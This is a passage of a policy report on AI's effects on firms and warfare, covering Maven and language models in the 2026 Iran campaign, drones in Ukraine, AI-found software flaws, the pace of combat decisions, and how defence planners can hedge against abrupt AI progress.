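If a small push had large effects, similar firms might differ widely in how much they use AI, with some using it for everything and others hardly at all. The French figures show no obvious sign of this. Use rises fairly gently with firm size, from 64% of firms with 20 to 49 employees to 83% of those with 1,000 or more. However, averages can hide a split between similar firms, and testing for one would require data on how intensively each firm uses AI.

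The evidence on whether adoption could be reversed is more mixed. Software developers in METR's experiments held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which looks like dependence, at least in one profession. The fall in junior hiring could create a deeper dependence. A firm that takes on few trainees now may have too few experienced people in the late 2030s to do the work unaided, or even to check the AI's output. This could happen without any manager intending it, and hiring more juniors would take years to fix it.

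For now, most firms could go back to working without AI. A tool that costs little to start using usually costs little to stop using. Only about 6% of the Canadian businesses that had adopted AI said they had cut jobs because of it, so the rest probably still employ people who know how to do the work without it. The share reporting job cuts was the same in both years of the survey, even as the number of adopters doubled.

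## What recent wars and cyber operations show about military change

In the wars of 2026, armed forces used AI to do familiar tasks faster. There is much less evidence that AI has changed how wars are fought, although cyber operations may be an exception. A headquarters can use AI heavily without its troops fighting any differently.

### What counts as a military revolution

"Cavalry to Computer", a 1994 article in *The National Interest* by the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, gave an influential definition of a military revolution. Armed forces build new technologies into many of their systems and combine them with new ways of operating and new organisations, which fundamentally changes how they fight. Their effectiveness increases dramatically, "often an order of magnitude or greater". Krepinevich counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the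 longbow to nuclear weapons.

Military change depends on organisation and tactics as well as technology. In 1940 the British and French had roughly as many tanks as the Germans, of similar quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Germany conquered France in six weeks mainly because it had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together and had created units, such as the panzer division, to do so.

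A military revolution can also be slow. Navies took about half a century to move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships. Krepinevich argued that people recognize suddenly that old ideas about war no longer work, and he compared this to water, which cools steadily and then freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. His analogy applies to war the idea that small gains can add up to a break. But armies, unlike physicists, have often learned where the threshold was only by losing battles. In the American Civil War, generals took years to see that rifled guns had made Napoleon's tactics disastrous.

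The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks strategists are too quick to see revolutions. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, in 2004 he listed six inventions whose effect on war people at the time had overestimated, including dynamite, the machine gun and the atom bomb. In his book *Military Power*, published that year, he argued that armies since 1918 have survived modern firepower in much the same way, by using cover, spreading out, suppressing the enemy with fire while small units move, and keeping reserves in depth. Deadlier weapons mostly harm troops who do this badly. On this view, how a force uses its people and weapons matters more than how new the weapons are.

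In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and change, so few navies have mastered them. Cheap innovations that fit existing habits spread quickly, so nobody keeps an advantage for long. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's many civilian and military uses to limit the advantage of being first, though using it well may require changes that established armed forces resist.

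*Engines of Power*, a study of electricity and AI, expects a longer delay. Technologies with many uses affect a wide range of military activities, but only after they have spread widely, and they favour armed forces backed by a strong industrial base. If AI follows that pattern, a war in 2026 would be too early to show its full effect.

### How to recognise a break

Krepinevich called the Gulf War of 1991 a precursor war rather than the revolution many people saw in it, because American forces had shown no dramatic change in doctrine and no major new kinds of unit. They had also dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as in the Linebacker air operations over Southeast Asia in 1972. He compared the war to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke the German lines within hours but nobody had planned what to do next.

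The three theories suggest what evidence would show a break. By Krepinevich's definition, the whole force, not just one office within it, should become roughly ten times as effective, and armed forces should be replacing old units and doctrines. By Biddle's argument, troops who use cover and dispersal well should start to suffer almost as badly as troops who don't. Horowitz's theory implies that forces that reorganise should pull ahead of richer ones that only buy the software. Old practice has only become faster if the same kinds of units attack the same kinds of targets for the same reasons, but more often.

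Horowitz doubts that a single moment will mark the change. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says it is wrong to ask what test would show AI to be the next nuclear weapon, because AI is not one device. This is a good reason not to expect a single decisive battle, but analysts could still measure whether a particular task, such as bombing or breaking into networks, had changed abruptly.

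### Language models in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the raid. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and said Anthropic had told it that the company had not discussed with the Pentagon the use of Claude for specific operations (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

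Nobody has published what Claude did in the raid. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, says Claude combined intelligence and helped shrink decision cycles to under 90 seconds. But the first claim is an inference from the software's design, and according to the essay's notes, the Pentagon has never confirmed the 90-second figure.

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February, is much better documented. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said publicly that the military used the Maven Smart System to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Maven is a software platform built by Palantir that grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video.

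*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, explains how the platform works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition software draws a box around a possible target, and a person checks it. Maven then uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft and weapons that could attack the target. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

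Before Maven, staff copied this information between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering instantly, the work could go about 33 times faster, so claims of a tenfold gain in this part of the work are plausible.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the military added a language model, Claude, to Maven in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets by type, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of damage reports. According to press reports, Claude did such work in Iran, but DefenseScoop notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, praised AI tools without naming any systems. He also said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

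The Pentagon said in a sworn statement that a different model, Grok, played a role in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The Pentagon made the statement to help block a lawsuit against data centres belonging to Grok's developer, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The military may well have used both models.

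Staff relied heavily on these tools. Breaking Defense reported that at the peak they used about 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) in a day, some 45 times as many as before. If Maven has 80,000 users, as CSIS estimates, that would be 250,000 tokens each, about what a heavy civilian user gets through. But the Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use produced in Iran. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir commented on Maven's performance to Al-Monitor (2026), which simply assumed that the system had been central to the pace of the strikes.

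### How fast the bombing was

American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran operations. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Admiral Cooper's description of the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, reported in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). A doubling in 23 years would not meet Krepinevich's standard for a military revolution.

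The first day is also poor evidence of how quickly AI can find targets. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says American forces were working through a long-standing list. Maven may have helped them rank those targets and match them to weapons, but much of the search happened before the war.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the United States and Israel together hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, more than in any other recent campaign by either country. The group, which monitors civilian harm, warns against treating targets, strikes and bombs as the same thing, since one target may take several strikes. Daily averages over whole campaigns show no obvious break. The older figures below come from *Early Lessons of Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) and, for the 1991 total, Air & Space Forces Magazine.

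| Campaign | Unit counted | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Strikes | 48,224 in 43 days | About 1,120 |
| Serbia, 1999 | Strike flights | 10,484 in 78 days | About 130 |
| Iraq, 2003 | Strike flights | Nearly 21,000 in four weeks | About 750 |
| Gaza, 2023 | Targets | 11,000 in 23 days | About 480 |
| Iran, 2026, US forces only | Targets | 13,000 in 38 days | About 340 |

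The campaigns differ in distance, fleets and aims, so the table can't isolate the effect of AI. It does show that air forces could sustain very intense bombing without language models. Better bombs also account for part of any gain in targets per flight. Hadley and colleagues quote a former Air Force chief who put the share of precision weapons at a little over 10% in 1991 and 60% to 70% by 1999.

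The pace of US strikes in Iran slowed even as staff gained experience with AI. By 23 March, US forces had hit more than 10,000 targets, about 420 a day, but they averaged only about 200 a day over the campaign's last two weeks. CSIS attributes an earlier slowdown, after the first ten days, to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and a dwindling target list. Finding and checking new targets still took time, though Maven is supposed to speed up this work. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that the programme can now handle 5,000 targets a day. If that is right, the campaign used about 7% of that capacity on an average day, and something other than software limited its pace.

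The clearest sign of a break is the drop in staff needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That is a hundredfold gain in one part of the work, although in an exercise no enemy is really trying to hide from the sensors or jam them. A corps that needs 1% of the targeting staff could reorganise its whole headquarters, and Krepinevich would give the gain more weight if armies did so.

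NATO has at least adopted the tool widely. Its version of Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Some later accounts date the announcement to August, when the centre posted the news on its site. This status means the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command. The system was also cleared for classified networks, but this is an administrative milestone and does not show how well the system performs in battle.

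SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that the NATO version has more than 10,000 users and that an eight-person team led the project. That fits Horowitz's theory, because a tool that a small team can introduce in about a year is unlikely to remain one country's advantage.

### More targets and better outcomes

Hitting targets faster can do disproportionately more lasting damage when the enemy is repairing them. If an enemy can repair 100 sites a day, a force that destroys 150 leaves a net 50 out of action each day, while one that destroys 300 leaves 200. Doubling the pace therefore quadruples the lasting damage. Klare cites American officials who similarly said that speed kept Iran from rebuilding its forces. Iranian missile and drone launches did fall sharply after the first four days.

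Arquilla, a veteran defence analyst, argues that none of this won the war. Iran did not submit, and he sees the campaign as one of many attempts to win by bombing an enemy's homeland. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, but lost the war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban withstood several weeks of strategic bombing and fell only when aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. He thinks AI makes this kind of bombing faster, but that it is still a mistake to expect such bombing to win wars.

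The campaign achieved much of its aim if that was to sink Iran's navy and wreck its missile factories. But if it was meant to make Iran's government give in, Arquilla is right, at least so far, that it failed. Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and could threaten ships there with the weapons it had left. More than three months after the war began, a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* described something like a ceasefire that both sides kept testing.

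Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* objects to judging air power in isolation, because the United States also used a naval blockade, sanctions and diplomacy. The same objection applies to judging AI by the war's outcome. A war can go badly for reasons that better targeting could not have changed, and this one cannot be compared with the same war fought without Maven. The outcome is therefore evidence against the claim that AI-aided bombing wins wars, but only weak evidence about whether AI improved the bombing.

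In March, Defense One (2026) identified the underlying problem as a focus on tactics, with no mechanism linking the targets to the aims of the war. In September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that the war had revealed a need for better planning over a 90-day period. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which AI is making abundant, from judgement about what to do with it. A staff that can produce ten plans in an hour still has to choose the one that serves a political purpose.

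On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps were out of date. Klare reports that a preliminary military assessment found the site on an AI-generated list that people had not supervised adequately, while officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. These explanations could both be true. Software that processes outdated data faster will also produce errors faster unless somebody checks for them.

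### Ukraine and the case for a new era

Scharre (2026), a former US Army Ranger who has written widely on autonomous weapons, calls the war with Iran America's "first taste of a new era of warfare". He says this because cheap drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and armed groups, which can now strike American forces far behind the front. His reasoning has little to do with how many targets the United States hit. It is compatible with Arquilla's criticism, which the failure to subdue Iran may even support.

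Arquilla also sees a transformation, but in Ukraine. One Ukrainian operator now often guides several drones, because AI can take over for the final attack. Arquilla thinks this has helped make the Russian advance slower than the British advance on the Somme in 1916. Zagorodnyuk's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) likewise credits Ukraine with changing military doctrine.

The war at sea comes closest to Krepinevich's tenfold standard. Ukraine used explosive drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars in total to sink or damage several warships worth hundreds of millions and largely neutralise Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But people steered most of these boats by remote control, so the success is good evidence for a revolution in drones and much weaker evidence for one in AI.

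On land, the static front fits Biddle's theory quite well. Drones detect any large group of troops gathering to attack, so soldiers have to spread out and hide, as they have had to since the First World War. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven team, told SIGNAL Media that Ukraine was still in a "World War I space". Armies had tanks and aircraft by 1918, he said, but needed radio to coordinate them well enough to move again. He hopes that software will now do what radio did, in which case the revolution is still to come.

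In a more sceptical War on the Rocks article, writers revising their own earlier views accept that drones matter and that small units can now do things that once required a state, but warn that innovation is not always revolutionary. A better test than the number of drones would be whether one side can use them to break through repeatedly, which neither side has done.

### Software flaws and the race to fix them

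Cyber operations are the strongest case for a break because they avoid most of the limits that slowed the bombing. An attack on a network needs no fuel, maintenance crews or aircraft, and the attacker can copy it at almost no cost. According to Small Wars Journal's *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (2026), finding flaws and combining them into a working attack can take hours with models such as Mythos Preview, instead of the weeks or months skilled teams needed. That would speed up a large part of the operation well over tenfold.

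The article, an opinion piece, argues that attackers gain most because they need only one way in, while defenders have to secure an entire system, test every repair and keep the system running while they install it. It predicts that military networks will stay online but become untrustworthy, sending fuel to the wrong place and listing supplies that don't exist.

Defenders have advantages too. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects everybody who installs it. A simple calculation shows how the balance might move. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders with equally good models each find the same share of them, independently. Defenders go first and repair what they find. The number of flaws an attacker can still use is then:

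usable flaws = 1,000 × share found × (1 − share found × share of systems repaired)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every system gets the repairs | Usable flaws, on average, if 60% of systems do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 94 |
| 50% | 250 | 350 |
| 90% | 90 | 414 |

In this calculation, if everyone installs patches, better models help attackers at first and then defenders, who eventually find nearly all the flaws. If four in ten systems remain unpatched, better models keep helping attackers. Real models probably find many of the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. The calculation suggests that attackers gain most against old power stations and ships at sea, where patching is slow, while well-run software companies may end up safer.

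The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested part of this. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that PHP's maintainers patched two critical flaws on 21 October that security researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before website owners could act. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

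By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Usable attacks therefore existed within five days, as the pessimists expected, but the disaster they feared did not follow in that time. Defenders had found the flaws first, and the publicity gave owners a strong reason to act quickly.

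The case still offers armed forces only modest reassurance. A quiet intruder who wants access for a future war would not cause a mass attack and might not show up in any report. Some owners also protected themselves by restricting their own services, which a website can do for a few days but an air-defence network can't do during a battle. Neither the PHP emergency nor Mythos shows that AI-written attacks have changed the result of a war. The evidence so far supports a discontinuity in what attackers can do, but the military effect is still unknown.

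### When combat becomes too fast for people

Some strategists expect a tipping point, which they call the battlefield singularity or hyperwar, when fighting becomes too fast for humans to take part in its decisions. Scharre described it to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, before the wars of 2026. Each side speeds up because the other might, even if neither wants to hand control to machines. This feedback makes "tipping point" a more accurate term here than in most military uses.

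The threshold is reached when an enemy's action leaves less time than a person needs to respond. A missile that travels a kilometre a second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away leaves half a minute, and several at once leave less time for each. Navies reached this threshold long ago, and since at least the 1980s warships have had automatic modes that detect and shoot down incoming missiles once a person switches them on. Forces have seldom used such modes in combat, and Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003.

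The bombing of Iran was not near this threshold, although some accounts suggest it was. The Cove calculates that the first 12 hours left under 48 seconds for a human to review each target. Arquilla calculates just under three minutes per target, based on a pace of 500 targets a day. Both figures assume that one person reviews every target in turn. If each review took ten minutes, 500 targets would take 83 hours of work, which about ten people could do in eight-hour shifts. Staff could also have reviewed targets on the old list before the war.

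The United States also chose its own pace, since Iran could do little to rush its decisions about which buildings to bomb. Even the US Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which Arquilla criticises, would allow ten minutes to review each target if about 170 people worked at once. If commanders don't provide enough reviewers, or if reviewers approve whatever the software suggests, human control will weaken because of staffing and habit rather than the speed of combat.

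In Ukraine, software already completes some attacks after jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator, but a person has usually picked the target. Scharre said in an interview that most drones there were remotely controlled and did not work together. He expected that it would be several decades before swarms fought each other along a whole front while humans watched like coaches on the sidelines. AI has advanced quickly since then, but armies would still have to build the swarms and learn to trust them.

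Cyber defence is probably nearest to the threshold. Malicious software can spread through a network faster than a duty officer can read the alert, and Arquilla reports broad agreement among the American services that AI should be free to mount cyber defences. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in this field. His main worry is a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other and escalate before anyone understands why, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading in a crash, but there is no outside authority that could halt fighting between two countries.

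## How defence planners can act while the question is open

Defence planners can act before anyone settles whether AI progress has departed from its earlier trend. They need to know the consequences of being wrong in either direction and how long each mistake would take to correct.

### Lead time and warning time

Defence planning starts with assumptions about whom a force might fight, when, and with what weapons. Staffs turn these assumptions into requirements, such as how quiet a submarine must be, and then compete for money to meet them. The Pentagon starts work on a year's budget about two years before it can spend the money, so a need identified in late 2026 would normally get its first funds in late 2028.

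Building the equipment takes much longer. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed earlier milestones without changing their delivery dates. The Pentagon's faster route is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

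Warning time is the period between the first sign of a threat and the day an enemy can use it. Planners can afford to wait for better evidence as long as this margin stays above zero:

margin = warning time − (time to notice + time to get money + time to build)

Suppose a rival needs eight years to get from the first sign to a working weapon. A planner who takes a year and a half to notice, two years to get money and twelve years to build a response will be seven and a half years late. If the response is new software for a ship that already has suitable computers, and the planner has money in reserve, installation might take a year and the response would be ready five and a half years early. A break in AI progress could shorten the warning time. Planners who relied on published benchmarks would have needed one to two years just to notice the break of 2024.

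Governments have been wrong about warning time before. In 1919 the British cabinet told its armed forces to assume no great war for ten years, and governments kept renewing the assumption until 1932, seven years before the Second World War began. Australia assumed it would have ten years' warning of a major attack until 2020, when its government decided the assumption was no longer safe.

### A century of science in ten years

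Long-lived equipment could fare badly if AI speeds up science. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The United States keeps submarines with nuclear missiles hidden at sea so that no enemy can destroy all its nuclear forces in a surprise attack, and it is now replacing them with 12 Columbia-class boats. Pruet and colleagues write that before the last boat first deploys, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's life.

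The arithmetic is sound. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025), the Navy bought the first boat in fiscal 2021 and plans to buy the last in fiscal 2035. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, gives a design life of 42 years and reports that the Navy's budget lists the first boat for delivery in March 2029. If the last boat takes about seven years to build, it will enter service around 2042 and retire around 2084. If undersea sensing advanced at ten times the old pace, by 2042 it would reach the level once expected for 2150, 66 years after the last boat retires.

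| Pace of undersea sensing from 2030 | Level reached in 2042, as a year on the old trend | When the level once expected for 2084 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2042 | 2084 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 2046 | 2072 |
| Twice as fast | 2054 | 2057 |
| Three times as fast | 2066 | 2048 |
| Ten times as fast | 2150 | 2035 |

Even a doubling would be serious, because the science of 2084 would arrive when the last boat still had 27 years to serve.

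The premise has much weaker support than the arithmetic. Pruet and colleagues offer it as a hypothetical case and write that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. That is also a tenfold speed-up, but a company's goal isn't evidence that it will happen. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry that AI could slow science by letting researchers get good predictions from wrong theories and so keep those theories longer.

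AI's mathematical results since then make much faster science easier to believe, but mathematics doesn't require building instruments and testing them at sea. If those steps take up a quarter of the research time and AI can't shorten them, the field can speed up at most fourfold.

A century's worth of progress might also fail to make submarines easy to find. Pruet and colleagues describe one way it could succeed, in which superconductors that work at higher temperatures make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI has begun to help search for such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote. The physics of seawater may limit any sensor, and better science would also help submarines hide. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, treat hiding and finding submarines as a contest in which AI can help both sides.

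A rival would then have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. Australia is buying a network of fixed and mobile undersea sensors for A$5.6 billion to A$8.3 billion. The programme runs from 2025 to 2040, according to The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026). A discovery in 2035 might therefore not endanger patrols until well into the 2040s, unless AI also speeds up factories and shipyards.

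In 2018 the Pentagon called its submarines "virtually undetectable" and promised to hedge against better detection. The Navy plans to keep up to five of the older Ohio-class boats in service for longer in case their replacements arrive late, and the first replacement is already 17 months behind schedule. Keeping the older boats would not help against a sensor that could find both classes, so the country's bombers and land-based missiles are a better hedge against that threat.

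### Two ways to be wrong

Planners can err by ignoring a real discontinuity or by rebuilding a force around a false one. Plummer (2025), a former US Army officer and defence official, argues in the War on the Rocks article *The Case for Caution* that the Pentagon has usually made the second mistake.

In the 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions for a war with battlefield nuclear weapons. Each of these "Pentomic" divisions had five battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for a long conventional fight. In the early 2000s the Army began to redesign itself around Future Combat Systems, a planned family of automated and unmanned vehicles. The technology did not mature, and Plummer puts the cost of the cancellation at tens of billions of dollars.

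One detail of his account is wrong. He blames the Pentagon's planning and budgeting process for the years the Army lost to the Pentomic design, but Robert McNamara introduced that process in the early 1960s, when the Army was already replacing the design. The correction matters a little because it means an armed force can make a bad bet quickly, even without a slow bureaucracy.

A bigger weakness is that Plummer looks mainly at bets that failed. The US Navy's bet on aircraft carriers paid off, and it shows how a force can prepare without committing itself. In the 1920s the Navy converted a coal ship and two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers, and used them in exercises while it kept its battleships. When carriers turned out to matter more than battleships, the Navy already had officers who knew how to fight with them.

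Plummer gives similar advice for AI. He wants the Pentagon to replace its outdated computer networks, have independent testers try to break each system before anyone uses it to attack targets, and let units experiment. He would delay any reorganisation around AI until the people who operate it trust it. He wrote before the war with Iran. The Army's success in exercises with about 20 targeting staff in place of 2,000 is a good reason to reorganise that kind of headquarters sooner, but not the infantry.

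Drones are an example of the first mistake. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, warned Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* against using a multimillion-dollar missile to shoot down a $20,000 drone. A $2 million missile costs as much as 100 such drones. The problem was foreseeable from the war in Ukraine, yet Stanley was still calling for change in May 2026, after weeks of war with Iran.

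### What each mistake might cost

Suppose a planner's existing plan assumes steady progress in AI. The planner can keep it, rebuild the force around AI now, or hedge by keeping most of the plan and paying for the ability to change it quickly. The losses below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the loss from meeting an abrupt change unprepared.

| Choice | Loss if AI improves steadily | Loss if AI changes abruptly | Largest regret |
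|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Rebuild around AI | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Hedge | 12 | 35 | 25 |

Regret is a planner's loss minus the smallest loss any choice would have brought in the same future. If the change is abrupt, for example, rebuilding loses 10 and hedging loses 35, so the regret from hedging is 25. That is the largest regret hedging can bring, and it is smaller than the largest regret from either of the other choices. Planners can make this comparison without estimating how likely an abrupt change is.

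With an estimate, the planner can compare expected losses. If p is the chance of abrupt change:

keep the plan: 100p

rebuild: 40 − 30p

hedge: 12 + 23p

Hedging has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 16% and 53%. At 30%, the expected loss is about 19 for hedging, 30 for keeping the plan and 31 for rebuilding. A planner who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 50% should therefore both hedge, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

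Other losses would give other answers.

| What changes | Keep the plan if p is below | Hedge if p is between | Rebuild if p is above | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 16% and 53% | 53% | Hedge |
| Warning comes late, so hedging loses 60 in an abrupt change | 23% | 23% and 36% | 36% | Rebuild |
| The hedge is costly and weak, losing 20 or 70 | 31% | Never | 31% | Rebuild |
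| The existing force copes better, losing only 40 in an abrupt change | 57% | Never | 57% | Hedge |
| Rebuilding is cheap, losing only 15 if progress is steady | 14% | Never | 14% | Rebuild |

A hedge is worth having only if it costs little and works in time. The last row suggests that planners should treat different parts of a force differently. A targeting office can return to its old software if the new software works poorly, so rebuilding the office early risks little. Rebuilding a submarine fleet early risks far more because the change would be very hard to reverse.

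When the two methods disagree, as they do when the existing force copes better, a planner who trusts the probabilities should minimise expected loss. A planner who thinks the probabilities are little better than guesses has more reason to minimise regret. Estimating the probabilities for AI involves a lot of guesswork, because even a real doubling in the pace of development could be a one-time gain or the start of a growing feedback loop.

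### Paying for the ability to change course

In the early 1990s, RAND researchers developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions their plan depends on and pick out those that could fail during its lifetime. For each of these they choose signposts that would show it failing, actions that might keep it true, and hedges in case it fails anyway. The Columbia programme, for example, depends on submarines being able to hide until the 2080s. A signpost might be a successful sea trial of a new sensor. The Navy could try to keep the assumption true by making its boats quieter, and could hedge by keeping the bombers and land-based missiles ready.

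The cheapest precaution on most ships and aircraft is replaceable software. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered managers who buy AI to insist on modular designs, documented well enough for another company to replace a part without the main contractor's help. A crew can load a new model in a day, but if the ship lacks the electrical power and cooling to run it, adding them may take months in a dockyard. Spare power, cooling and space are useful however fast AI advances.

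GAO recommends that programmes first deliver a basic version that troops can use, and drop any technology that would delay it. For AI, this could mean launching a ship with proven combat software and adding the AI when it works. By contrast, GAO reported in June 2026 that the US Army's augmented-reality headgear still had no operational capability after three attempts in eight years.

Armed forces may also need a lot of computing power at short notice. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to get it, from the political decision until the capacity is available for national use. A country with many data centres could do badly on this measure if it had no contracts with their owners and no secure connections.

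Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon was planning national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts, regional ones of more than 10, and portable units of up to one megawatt for use in the field. New infrastructure has taken three to five years to build, so the Pentagon is using commercial capacity in the meantime. He also said that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Reserve computing capacity kept in one place could therefore be lost on the first day of a war.

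Staged contracts let a planner commit money as the evidence arrives. The Navy left three years between the first two Columbia boats so it could correct design faults before building more. It then asked Congress for authority to buy boats three to seven, due between 2026 and 2030, in a single contract. Buying them together lowers the price but makes those boats expensive to change. Boats eight to twelve come later, so a review in 2029 could still alter their design or the number the Navy buys. Software contracts can be much shorter, and Stanley said his office had cut the time to award some of its contracts from years to as little as 45 days.

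### Indicators with decisions attached

A hedge fails if nobody uses it in time. When a warning appears, officials whose programmes are at risk have every reason to ask for one more study. It is harder to do this if they agreed beforehand what they would do at a given reading. A navy might adopt rules like these, with thresholds chosen here only as examples:

| Indicator | Reading that triggers action | Decision agreed beforehand |
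|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to the pace of AI research, as outside evaluators estimate it | It rises by a quarter or more within a year | Start using the reserved computing power and review all plans that assume steady progress |
| Delay before freely available models match the best ones | It grows from months to more than a year | Pay for closer access to the leading developers |
| Sea trials of new sensors | One finds a quiet submarine at several times the previous range | Pause the design of boats eight to twelve |
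| Exercises against opponents who jam and deceive | Small AI-equipped units repeatedly beat larger ordinary ones | Convert one brigade and test it for a year |

None of these readings triggers a complete rebuild, because indicators give false alarms. One positive result from Ho and colleagues' test for faster AI progress would raise a planner's estimate of the chance of a doubling from 10% to only about 23%. A second, fully independent test with the same error rate would raise it to about 43%. A second test that used the same benchmarks would add much less, so sea trials and exercises are valuable partly because they rely on different evidence. A planner can reasonably start cheap preparations after one alarm and wait for a second before doing anything hard to undo.

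### Whether a sudden lead would last

Some people think hedging is hopeless because the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI would dominate the others for good. Pruet and colleagues name Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the scenario *AI 2027* as works in which even a small early lead could become decisive. The argument needs all of the following:

1. One state's AI pulls far ahead of its rivals' within a short time.
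2. Its rivals can't copy the advance before it matters.
3. The leader turns the advance into military power faster than they can respond.
4. That power can disarm them, including their nuclear forces.
5. The leader uses its position to stop anyone from catching up later.

A large lead could open quickly if AI research has become a growing feedback loop. The leader might also move ahead in many fields at once, because models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, as Pruet and colleagues point out. They add that steady gains could have sudden military effects through planning. Suppose a retreat looks like a weakness for six moves but proves to be a trap on the eighth. An opponent whose AI can reliably plan only seven moves ahead will fall into the trap, and planning one move further would prevent that. A large lead may not open, but planners can't rule it out.

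The premise that rivals can't copy an advance looks weaker. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute writes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about three months behind the best ones. Models running on ordinary consumer hardware can match the best models' abilities within a year. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons. The physics has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built them because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI chips are sold around the world, and export controls have stopped only some of the trade.

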